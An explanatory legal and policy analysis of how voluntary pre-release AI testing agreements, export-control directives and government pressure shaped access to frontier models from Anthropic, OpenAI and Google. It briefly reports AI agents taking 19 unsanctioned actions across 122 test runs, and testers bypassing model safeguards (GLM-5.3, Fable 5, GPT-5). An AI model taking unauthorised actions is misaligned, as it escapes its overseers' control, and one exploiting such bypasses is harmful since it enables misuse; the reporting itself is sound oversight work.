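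There are good reasons to keep much of this secret. Developers would be reluctant to lend a model without its safeguards if the testers' notes might reach a competitor. Attackers could follow a full account of how testers got past a safeguard until the developer fixed the weakness. The institute also has to keep its test questions secret if it wants to reuse them.

Confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking the work. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview as dangerously good at hacking, sceptics suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI tried to settle the matter from public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Claims about a model that anyone can download are much easier to check. The US institute published an assessment of GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, ran their own tests, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64%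 and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with the maker of GLM-5.3 and has an interest in that result, but other researchers can repeat the experiment, which they cannot do with a government test of an unreleased American model.

Most of the reasons for secrecy apply to the notes, the attack methods and the test questions, and much less to a score for a named model that the public can already use. The UK institute has published such scores while continuing to receive models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that developers can tolerate their publication. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September 2026, but there is no public evidence that the published scores were a reason.

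## Can either side withdraw or hold back a model?

A developer can hold back a model without ending its agreement, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1. People who call testing "voluntary" may mean that a developer has any of four freedoms:

1. to end the agreement
2. to withhold a particular model while the agreement continues
3. to release a model before the testers have finished
4. to ignore what the testers find

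An agreement can give a developer some freedoms without others. It could let the developer leave on 30 days' notice but require it to submit every major model until then. Another agreement could let the developer choose which models to submit but require it to wait for the results of any test that begins. A government institute may also be free to end the agreement or turn down a model that a developer offers.

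### Ending the agreement

NIST's May 2026 announcement does not mention withdrawal or notice. Either side can leave NIST's consortium agreement on 30 days' notice, so the testing agreements may well have a similar clause, but that is a guess. In Britain, a developer could abandon its memorandum without legal consequences because the memorandum is not binding, though it might still have to give notice under a separate access contract. No developer or institute appears to have publicly ended a testing agreement.

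Leaving a contract frees a party from future duties but not from those it already has. Someone who ends a van rental early still has to return the van. In *Litton v. NLRB* (1991), the US Supreme Court said that contractual duties normally end with the contract, but that rights which have already accrued generally survive. A printing company in that case had laid off workers after its agreement with their union expired. The union lost because the workers' claimed right to have layoffs follow seniority had not accrued by then.

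If a developer gives an institute secret technical notes in March and the agreement ends in June, the institute's duty to protect those notes should continue after June, because it arose when the notes were shared. A duty to return or delete material also has to survive, since it mostly matters once the work is over. Careful drafters list such duties in a "survival clause" to avoid disputes. But if a developer has promised to hand over next year's model and the agreement ends before that model exists, the developer never has to supply it.

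One side may give notice to end the agreement while a test is under way. Suppose the institute starts a three-week test on 1 June and the developer gives notice on 5 June. With a 30-day notice period, the agreement lasts until 5 July and the institute has time to finish. With a seven-day period, the agreement ends on 12 June, about halfway through the test.

The notice period matters more if the institute has its own copy of the model, because it could keep testing until the period ends, unless the agreement lets the developer recall the copy sooner. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off access on 5 June whatever the agreement requires. That might be a breach of contract, but the government would have only the same limited remedies as for a missed test. The institute could probably still write up what it had already learned, as long as it protected the developer's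 secrets and the agreement did not require it to destroy its records.

### New terms for a new administration

The Trump administration kept the Biden administration's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but changed their terms. In May 2026, NIST disclosed that the parties had renegotiated the agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's main statement of AI policy. NIST did not say when the renegotiation took place, who asked for it or which clauses changed.

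The new terms probably focus more on national security, in line with Lutnick's 2025 instructions to the institute. NIST announced agreements on "AI safety research" in 2024 and on "frontier AI national security testing" in 2026. But these phrases come from the titles of press notices, which are weak evidence of the terms, and the companies may have wanted changes of their own.

If the 2024 memoranda were contracts, the government would have needed each company's consent to change them. But a party that can leave at short notice has a strong bargaining position, because it can threaten to end the agreement unless the other side accepts new terms. The developers could have made the same threat. A new administration can therefore reshape these arrangements without a new law from Congress and without telling the public what it changed.

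According to Axios, the institute continued to evaluate models after the change of government, although people had expected it to shift from AI safety to accelerating AI.

Renegotiation can also affect existing duties. If the new memorandum completely replaces the old one, a developer would want the new text to state that secrets the developer shared in 2024 keep at least the protection they had then. Otherwise the two sides could disagree about which document covers those secrets.

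### The 2024 reports about Britain

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that leading developers and governments had committed to work together on testing new models before their release. By the following spring, Politico had reported that this had largely not happened. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of Politico's findings, only Google DeepMind had shared its models with the UK institute before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not.

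Anthropic released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

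It is hard to say that any of these companies broke a promise, because a general commitment to work together on testing does not specify which models a company will hand over or how early.

Those reports are now out of date. By November 2024 the UK institute had tested 16 models, including one from OpenAI, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). Google DeepMind gave it Gemini 3 before deployment, according to the parliamentary question that Narayan answered in January 2026. In 2026 the institute also tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

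### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind had the best record in the 2024 reports, but the next dispute was about one of its models. On 25 March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public for free, without publishing any information about safety testing. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card (a document describing a model and its safety tests) because the release was "experimental", according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

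Six days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had carried out its own evaluations before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The company did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the UK institute had taken part. It later disclosed using outside testers but did not name them.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking public commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Fortune reported. The letter, published by PauseAI (2025), called the release "a troubling breach of trust". Google DeepMind then told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute and outside experts, including the testing company Apollo Research, but that the institute had received it only after the March release.

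The lawmakers' complaint was stronger on disclosure than on access. By their own account, Google had promised to use independent evaluators before deployment "as appropriate", which let it decide that a particular model did not need them. It also had not promised the UK institute early access to every model. But it took about five months to tell the public when the institute had received this one, despite having promised to be open about its testing.

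### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations received access but the UK institute did not, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That claim is hard to reconcile with Google's own account of Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the reports about Claude 3.

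Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had left out the institute. In its launch announcement, it described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to widen access. That month, after months of talks, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5, but it still could not use Mythos 5.1.

A British government spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra. The spokesperson did not criticise Anthropic.

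On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute would not get access to test these either. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, and both companies declined to comment.

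A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Yet the UK institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month. The two are consistent if American officials saw Astra first, since the request was about the order of testing and was not a permanent ban.

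The Trump administration soon dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Narayan said the next day that the institute would keep its early access and that Britain had worked closely with the US to secure it. He was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on somebody else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

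The official position had not changed by December. On 3 December, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told MPs that the institute continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The next day, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland told a committee chair that the company looked forward to continuing its work with the institute (White, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). Neither statement shows whether the institute has tested Mythos 5.1.

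### When another government objects

If Anthropic had signed a contract under English law promising the institute early access to Mythos 5.1, a White House request to withhold the model would not normally excuse the company from providing it, because the company would still be legally free to do so. It would have to either break the contract or go against its own government's wishes.

An American law against sharing the model might excuse Anthropic from its promise to give access. In *Ralli Bros v Compañía Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920), an English company had agreed to pay a Spanish shipowner to carry jute from Calcutta to Barcelona, with part of the price due in Spain. Spanish law then capped the price below the agreed rate. The Court of Appeal refused to make the company pay more than the cap, because paying more in Spain would have broken Spanish law. If Anthropic could give access only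 from the United States and American law prohibited that, an English court might refuse to enforce Anthropic's promise for a similar reason.

On 12 June 2026 Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two earlier models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A British institute that wanted reliable access would therefore need both a binding contract with the developer and the American government's agreement not to interfere, or at least a clause setting out what happens if that government interferes.

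### Criticism instead of lawsuits

None of these disputes appears to have led to a legal claim or a formal finding that a developer broke an agreement. In July 2025, an MP asked the British government to assess Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected companies "to stand by their agreements", but she did not say whether Google had done so. She also welcomed the company's new safety framework (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

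The Seoul commitments provided for no court or tribunal, and Britain's memorandum with Anthropic did not promise access to Mythos 5.1. The government also had a practical reason to avoid confrontation, because the institute would want to test each company's next model, and suing a developer over one missed test could mean losing several later ones.

The developers did attract bad publicity. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent", according to The Next Web. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute which relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, blamed a wider change in Washington, where he thinks officials increasingly treat America's lead in AI as a security asset. He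 called any British AI strategy that depends on the testing institute for more than two years "unserious". If McBride is right, a British law requiring tests would not solve the problem by itself, because the American government could still object to giving the institute access to the models.

Parliament was already asking about legislation before news of the Mythos 5.1 decision spread. In August, after the institute caught AI agents taking unauthorised actions during its tests, Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a legal duty, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In a letter dated 4 September, five days before the news spread, a committee chair asked him whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

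### Releasing before the tests are finished

Developers have worried about slow testing from the start. In early 2024, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta pressed the UK institute to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found risks, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. The summary added that no policy prevented a company from releasing a model that the testers had found risky.

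No public text or official statement since then describes a duty to wait. NIST's notices do not say whether the developer must wait for the institute's report, and Google DeepMind's memorandum with Britain does not cover release dates. An unpublished agreement could include a minimum testing period, but neither side has mentioned one.

Access to a model before release does not guarantee enough time to test it thoroughly. If a developer gives the institute a login on the Monday before a Friday launch, the institute can run some automated tests but probably cannot finish a careful search for ways around the safeguards. Both sides could still truthfully say that the institute had tested the model before release.

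Even a compulsory test might leave developers free to decide whether to release a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework that would require the US institute to evaluate models before release. The US institute could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The think tank pointed out that the requirement would have force only if the US institute had enough staff and tools to keep up with every launch.

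Developers can delay a model for longer than anyone asks them to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model so that researchers could develop new protections (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic made this decision itself, so it is not evidence that an institute can require a delay.

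### Ignoring the findings

NIST's phrase "voluntary product improvements" suggests that developers can decide what to do with the results. Developers often act on them. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which led to fixes in the products, OpenAI's policy enforcement, and the training of its filters. Companies have good reasons to fix the flaws testers find, because hostile users may find them too.

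These examples probably make developers look more responsive than they are, since companies are keener to announce that they fixed a weakness than that they chose to leave one. Anthropic launched Fable 5 after the UK institute had found ways around the model's safeguards, but that does not prove the company ignored the warning. A developer might fix nine of 12 weaknesses and decide that the other three are too hard to exploit to justify a delay, which could be reasonable or not depending on what those three are.

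Some test results come after a model has launched. In late July 2026, the institute tested agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, launched the month before, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test runs but identified no real-world harm. None of the published memoranda would have required either company to withdraw its model, however serious the results.

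## How voluntary is testing when the government has other powers?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for the general public. It acted under export-control law, which governs what companies may send abroad, not under a testing agreement. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government review their models before release. Developers can legally decline, but they now have to consider what else the government could do to them if they do.

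### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers pre-release review. It gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

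The other job was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer would be able to:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, partly to protect critical infrastructure

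The order provides for "appropriate" protection of the developer's secrets, including against hackers and insiders, and for limits on how officials use the model. It leaves the details to the framework.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and that the order sets no date for anyone else. The period is therefore not a waiting period before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October, it could give the government access from the beginning of September. The public might get the model a week after the banks, or never. Because the period is "up to" 30 days, a three-day review would also fit the text.

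The order does not set a pass mark, give officials the power to refuse a release, or penalise a developer that does not take part. Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models.

That clause means officials cannot use section 3 as their authority for a licensing rule, but it does not forbid a licensing rule under another law. Section 5 adds that the order does not impair any authority the law already gives an agency. The order therefore left the Commerce Department's power over exports intact.

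### What an executive order can do to a company

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Officials have to follow it, but a private company must do so only if the order rests on a power from Congress or the Constitution. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that Truman had no such power, and the government returned the mills to the companies.

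An executive order backed by a statute can impose legal duties. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

Executive Order 14409 names no statute as the basis for its review scheme. Just Security's article argues that courts would quickly block any attempt to build a compulsory permit system on the order, which seems right. A developer that ignores the order and releases its model breaks none of the order's rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

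Under section 5, the order does not give developers any enforceable rights against the government either. If an NSA employee leaked a developer's model, the developer could not sue for breach of the order's "appropriate" protections and would have to rely on a signed agreement or trade secret law.

### The directive to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. The US government and the UK institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company, cited by the Miami Herald, said the government had also approved the release.

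Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Newstimes, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). That covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

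The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the directive was justified. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It said it was complying with the directive but disagreed with it, and that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process.

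On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that everyone else still needed a licence. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

The withdrawal of the licence requirement was conditional. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce "reserves the right" to consider reimposing the requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails "to adhere to its commitments".

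Anthropic published its own, more detailed list the same day in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company promised designated government partners earlier access to its most significant new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests. It presented this as an expansion of nearly two years of work on pre-deployment testing.

A public announcement of this kind is probably not a contract, and a court would be unlikely to award damages if Anthropic broke it. But Commerce could respond to a broken commitment by requiring a licence again, which could take a product off the market overnight. That may be a much stronger sanction than damages under an enforceable testing contract, because the government could probably recover little for a missed test. It is less clear whether skipping a test would count as a breach. The three commitments in Lutnick's letter are broad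 and, as Spencer Fane describes them, none specifically requires Anthropic to submit every new model.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to start with a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

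OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that it was acting at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. It also wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe a stricter arrangement, in which customers needed government clearance. They report that, in practice, OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. Neither account makes clear what would have happened if OpenAI had admitted a customer that officials disliked.

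OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* cites a report by The Information that Lutnick called Altman after the company had already told senior officials about the limited release. Lutnick reportedly warned OpenAI not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies. He had sent his letter to Anthropic about two weeks earlier.

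The US institute ran more tests, and GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies". According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes", which he did not describe, during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick.

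### The framework in August

On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework had been ready by its deadline, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to The Next Web. The next day officials met those three companies, along with Meta, Nvidia and others, at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

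The administration has not made the text public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies that "agreed" signed something or only said they would cooperate. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way. If it does, the existing testing agreements may govern much of the practical work, but it is unclear how they relate to the framework.

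### Is this a licence in all but name?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, a technology policy expert at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but he thinks the steps add up to one because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public can have it. He sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI's quick agreement two weeks later as proof that the threat worked.

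The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) takes a similar view to Conner's, describing a "de facto involuntary" licensing regime whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists basic facts that were still unknown by October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

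The administration replies that no developer has to join. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the White House official quoted by Axios described all the testing and meetings as voluntary. On this view, export control is a separate power with its own statute, and Commerce has used it on advanced chips for years. Commerce would have had the same power over Fable 5 even if Trump had never signed the June order.

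The Anthropic case gives this reply some support. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch, so the directive does not look like a punishment for refusing a test. The case also means a developer cannot protect itself from export controls by cooperating.

Official testimony in July made the two powers look less separate. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that handles export controls. At a House budget hearing, a congressman questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if they bypass the process in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). He was not announcing a policy, but his bureau would use those tools, so a company's lawyers would have to take the remark seriously.

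"De facto licensing" is a fair description of the pressure on OpenAI in June, but under a legal licensing system, releasing a model without permission is itself illegal. If OpenAI had ignored the White House and released GPT-5.6 to everyone, it would not have broken any law that officials have pointed to. To stop the release, the government would have had to issue a directive like the one Anthropic received, and that directive would have needed a legal basis. Anthropic did face a legal licence requirement, but it covered only foreign access. The company could lawfully have kept serving Americans if it had been able to tell which users were American.

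### Informal coercion

In the late 1950s, a Rhode Island commission began sending book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done about the lists. The commission had no power to ban a book, and the state argued that distributors were free to ignore its advice. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats".

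The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to be lenient about unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the claim proceed. A claimant must show that a person could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned any consequences.

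OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it was threatened. Lutnick had just shown what he could do to a competitor, and he reportedly warned Altman by telephone. The White House could not defend itself merely by calling its request voluntary, since Rhode Island tried that and lost. But OpenAI's own statements would weaken its claim. It wrote that it was taking the step because it believed this was "the strongest path to broader availability", which sounds like a business judgement. A developer that wanted to preserve a coercion claim would be wise to put its objections in writing at the time.

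The bigger difficulty is that both cases rest on the First Amendment, so the developer would have to prove that officials were trying to suppress expression. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights are speech at all. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. But the court also accepted that the government has more room to regulate code because of what code can do. Officials who wanted to delay GPT-5.6 because it might help hackers would argue that they were concerned with what the model can do. The developer's case would be far stronger if officials had demanded that a model stop criticising the president.

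Anthropic might have preferred to claim retaliation, which would require showing that the government issued the directive at least partly to punish it for something it had said. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with the company, publicly celebrated the export controls, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. But Hegseth does not run the Commerce Department, and Commerce could point to the Amazon report as another explanation for the directive.

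Customers would find it harder to sue than developers would. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users alleged that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. They lost because they could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals or were likely to cause more. A business shut out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have to prove that OpenAI would otherwise have let it in.

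### An agreement signed under pressure

A developer might also sign a testing agreement because it fears an export directive, then try to escape the agreement by claiming duress. Under federal contract law, it would have to prove that it accepted the terms involuntarily, that it had no real alternative, and that the government's coercive acts left it in that position.

Those acts must also be wrongful. In *Rumsfeld v. Freightliner* (2003), the Federal Circuit explained that this generally means they are illegal or breach a contract or the duty of good faith. Threatening to use a lawful power for a proper purpose is usually just hard bargaining. If Commerce has the power to require a licence for a model, an official can probably say so during negotiations without invalidating the agreement.

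A developer that won a duress claim might not gain much. Duress lets the victim cancel the contract, but a developer whose agreement has a 30-day exit clause can already do that by giving written notice. After cancelling, it would fear an export directive as much as before.

### Review under the Administrative Procedure Act

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or "arbitrary", meaning that the agency did not explain them sensibly. The developer would have to show that an agency had taken a final action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences.

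A request probably fails this test. In *Holistic Candlers v. FDA* (2012), companies that sold candles for cleaning ears challenged warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration. The agency had written that the candles were unapproved medical devices and that it might take enforcement action. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because the letters themselves did not require the companies to do anything. The request to OpenAI was even less formal. It also came from White House offices, and the Act does not apply to the president or to offices that only advise him.

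The directive to Anthropic was different because it imposed a licence requirement with immediate effect. Wilful violations of export-control law are punishable by up to 20 years in prison. In an ordinary case, Anthropic could have argued that the decision was arbitrary because, according to the company's own tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Kessler told the House hearing that the directive followed the government's evaluation of the risks, and a court would normally have asked to see that evaluation.

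But Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on judicial review (50 U.S.C. 4821). The weakest form of government pressure therefore does not qualify for review under those rules because it is only a request, and the strongest form, an export control decision, is exempt from them.

### The limits of export control

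Under the exemption, a developer can challenge a directive mainly by claiming that Commerce violated the Constitution or acted completely outside the powers Congress gave it. The second claim is very hard to win, because the developer has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition. An ordinary mistake about what the law means is not enough. Changji Esquel, a textile company in China's Xinjiang region, made this kind of claim after Commerce restricted exports to it over alleged forced labour. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the company was unlikely to succeed.

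Anthropic could have tried several arguments against the directive. Commerce issued it as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. No previous letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

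The letter cited two sources of authority, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, which is an odd basis for cutting off civilian users in Canada. The other, 50 U.S.C. 4817, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and provides for an interagency process, with public comment, to identify that technology. Kessler testified that the letter had no interagency review and did not need one. Anthropic could have asked whether the government had identified its models through the statutory process.

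The Harvard Law Review essay focuses on the word "export". Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet types a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on a server. For a foreigner inside the United States, the regulations define an export as a "release" of technology or source code, and Commerce has said that merely having potential access is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein thinks it did so because existing law did not traditionally reach that far.

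Commerce could respond that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its replies and training their own models on them, a process called distillation. Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could also treat the replies themselves as controlled technology when they contain information needed to build hacking tools. That argument would more easily justify restricting some replies than cutting off every foreign user. It would probably depend on how well the model's safeguards work, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

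The Harvard essay calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain", and Rozenshtein calls the authority plausible. Both views can be right because the strength of the government's case depends on the standard of review. Under ordinary review, Anthropic would have had a good chance of persuading a judge that using a chatbot is not an export. Under the stricter standard, the government may only need a plausible reading of the law, so Anthropic would probably have lost on that point. The missing interagency process might have been a better argument because it concerns a specific step in the statute.

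Anthropic does not appear to have sued. It complied, negotiated and had both models back within three weeks, less time than most lawsuits take. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a model over the internet is not a release of technology and that the models are protected "informational materials".

Because Commerce lifted the controls a week later, the government could argue that a court had nothing left to decide. The Supreme Court limited that argument in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), brought by a man whom the government removed from its No Fly List after he sued. The government must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to repeat the conduct, which would be difficult here because Lutnick's letter expressly reserves the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

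## Have the terms been published?

Nobody appears to have published or leaked an agreement that governs the testing of an unreleased frontier model. Britain and Australia have published the full text of some memoranda, but those mostly concern other kinds of cooperation. The American memoranda remain private, and the Trump administration is resisting a lawsuit over the text of the 2026 framework.

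### What the public can read

The full text of an agreement lets readers check what the parties promised and what they left out. A summary is less useful because one of the parties wrote it, usually to explain the aims of the work rather than who pays if something goes wrong. A press notice may contain little beyond names, a date and a few quotations from executives.

A published agreement may not be the one that governs the testing. An MP who heard that the "full details" of Britain's agreements were on GOV.UK could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that they included the testing terms.

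| Agreement | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| US institute with Anthropic and OpenAI (2024) | NIST's notice | Both memoranda |
| The renegotiated versions of those memoranda | NIST's statement that the parties renegotiated them | The new texts, their dates and the changes |
| US institute with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (2026) | NIST's notice and Microsoft's announcement | The agreements and their legal form |
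| NIST's AI consortium | The 2023 template and NIST's answers to questions about the 2026 amendments | Members' research plans |
| The 2026 framework | The executive order behind it and press reports | The framework and a list of participants |
| DSIT with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Full texts | Any testing or confidentiality contracts beneath them |
| UK institute with Google DeepMind (research) | The institute's summary | The memorandum |
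| UK institute with Microsoft (2026) | Microsoft's announcement | The agreement |
| Australia with Anthropic | Full text | Any separate arrangement for a particular test |
| Japan's institute with Anthropic and OpenAI | Official summaries | The memoranda |
| South Korea with Anthropic and OpenAI | Announcements and press reports | The memoranda |

The consortium template is the only text in the table that is both public and meant to be binding. NIST wanted hundreds of organisations to sign the same document, so publishing it was convenient. NIST negotiates with frontier developers individually, so it has no such reason to publish those agreements.

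### NIST's refusal in 2024

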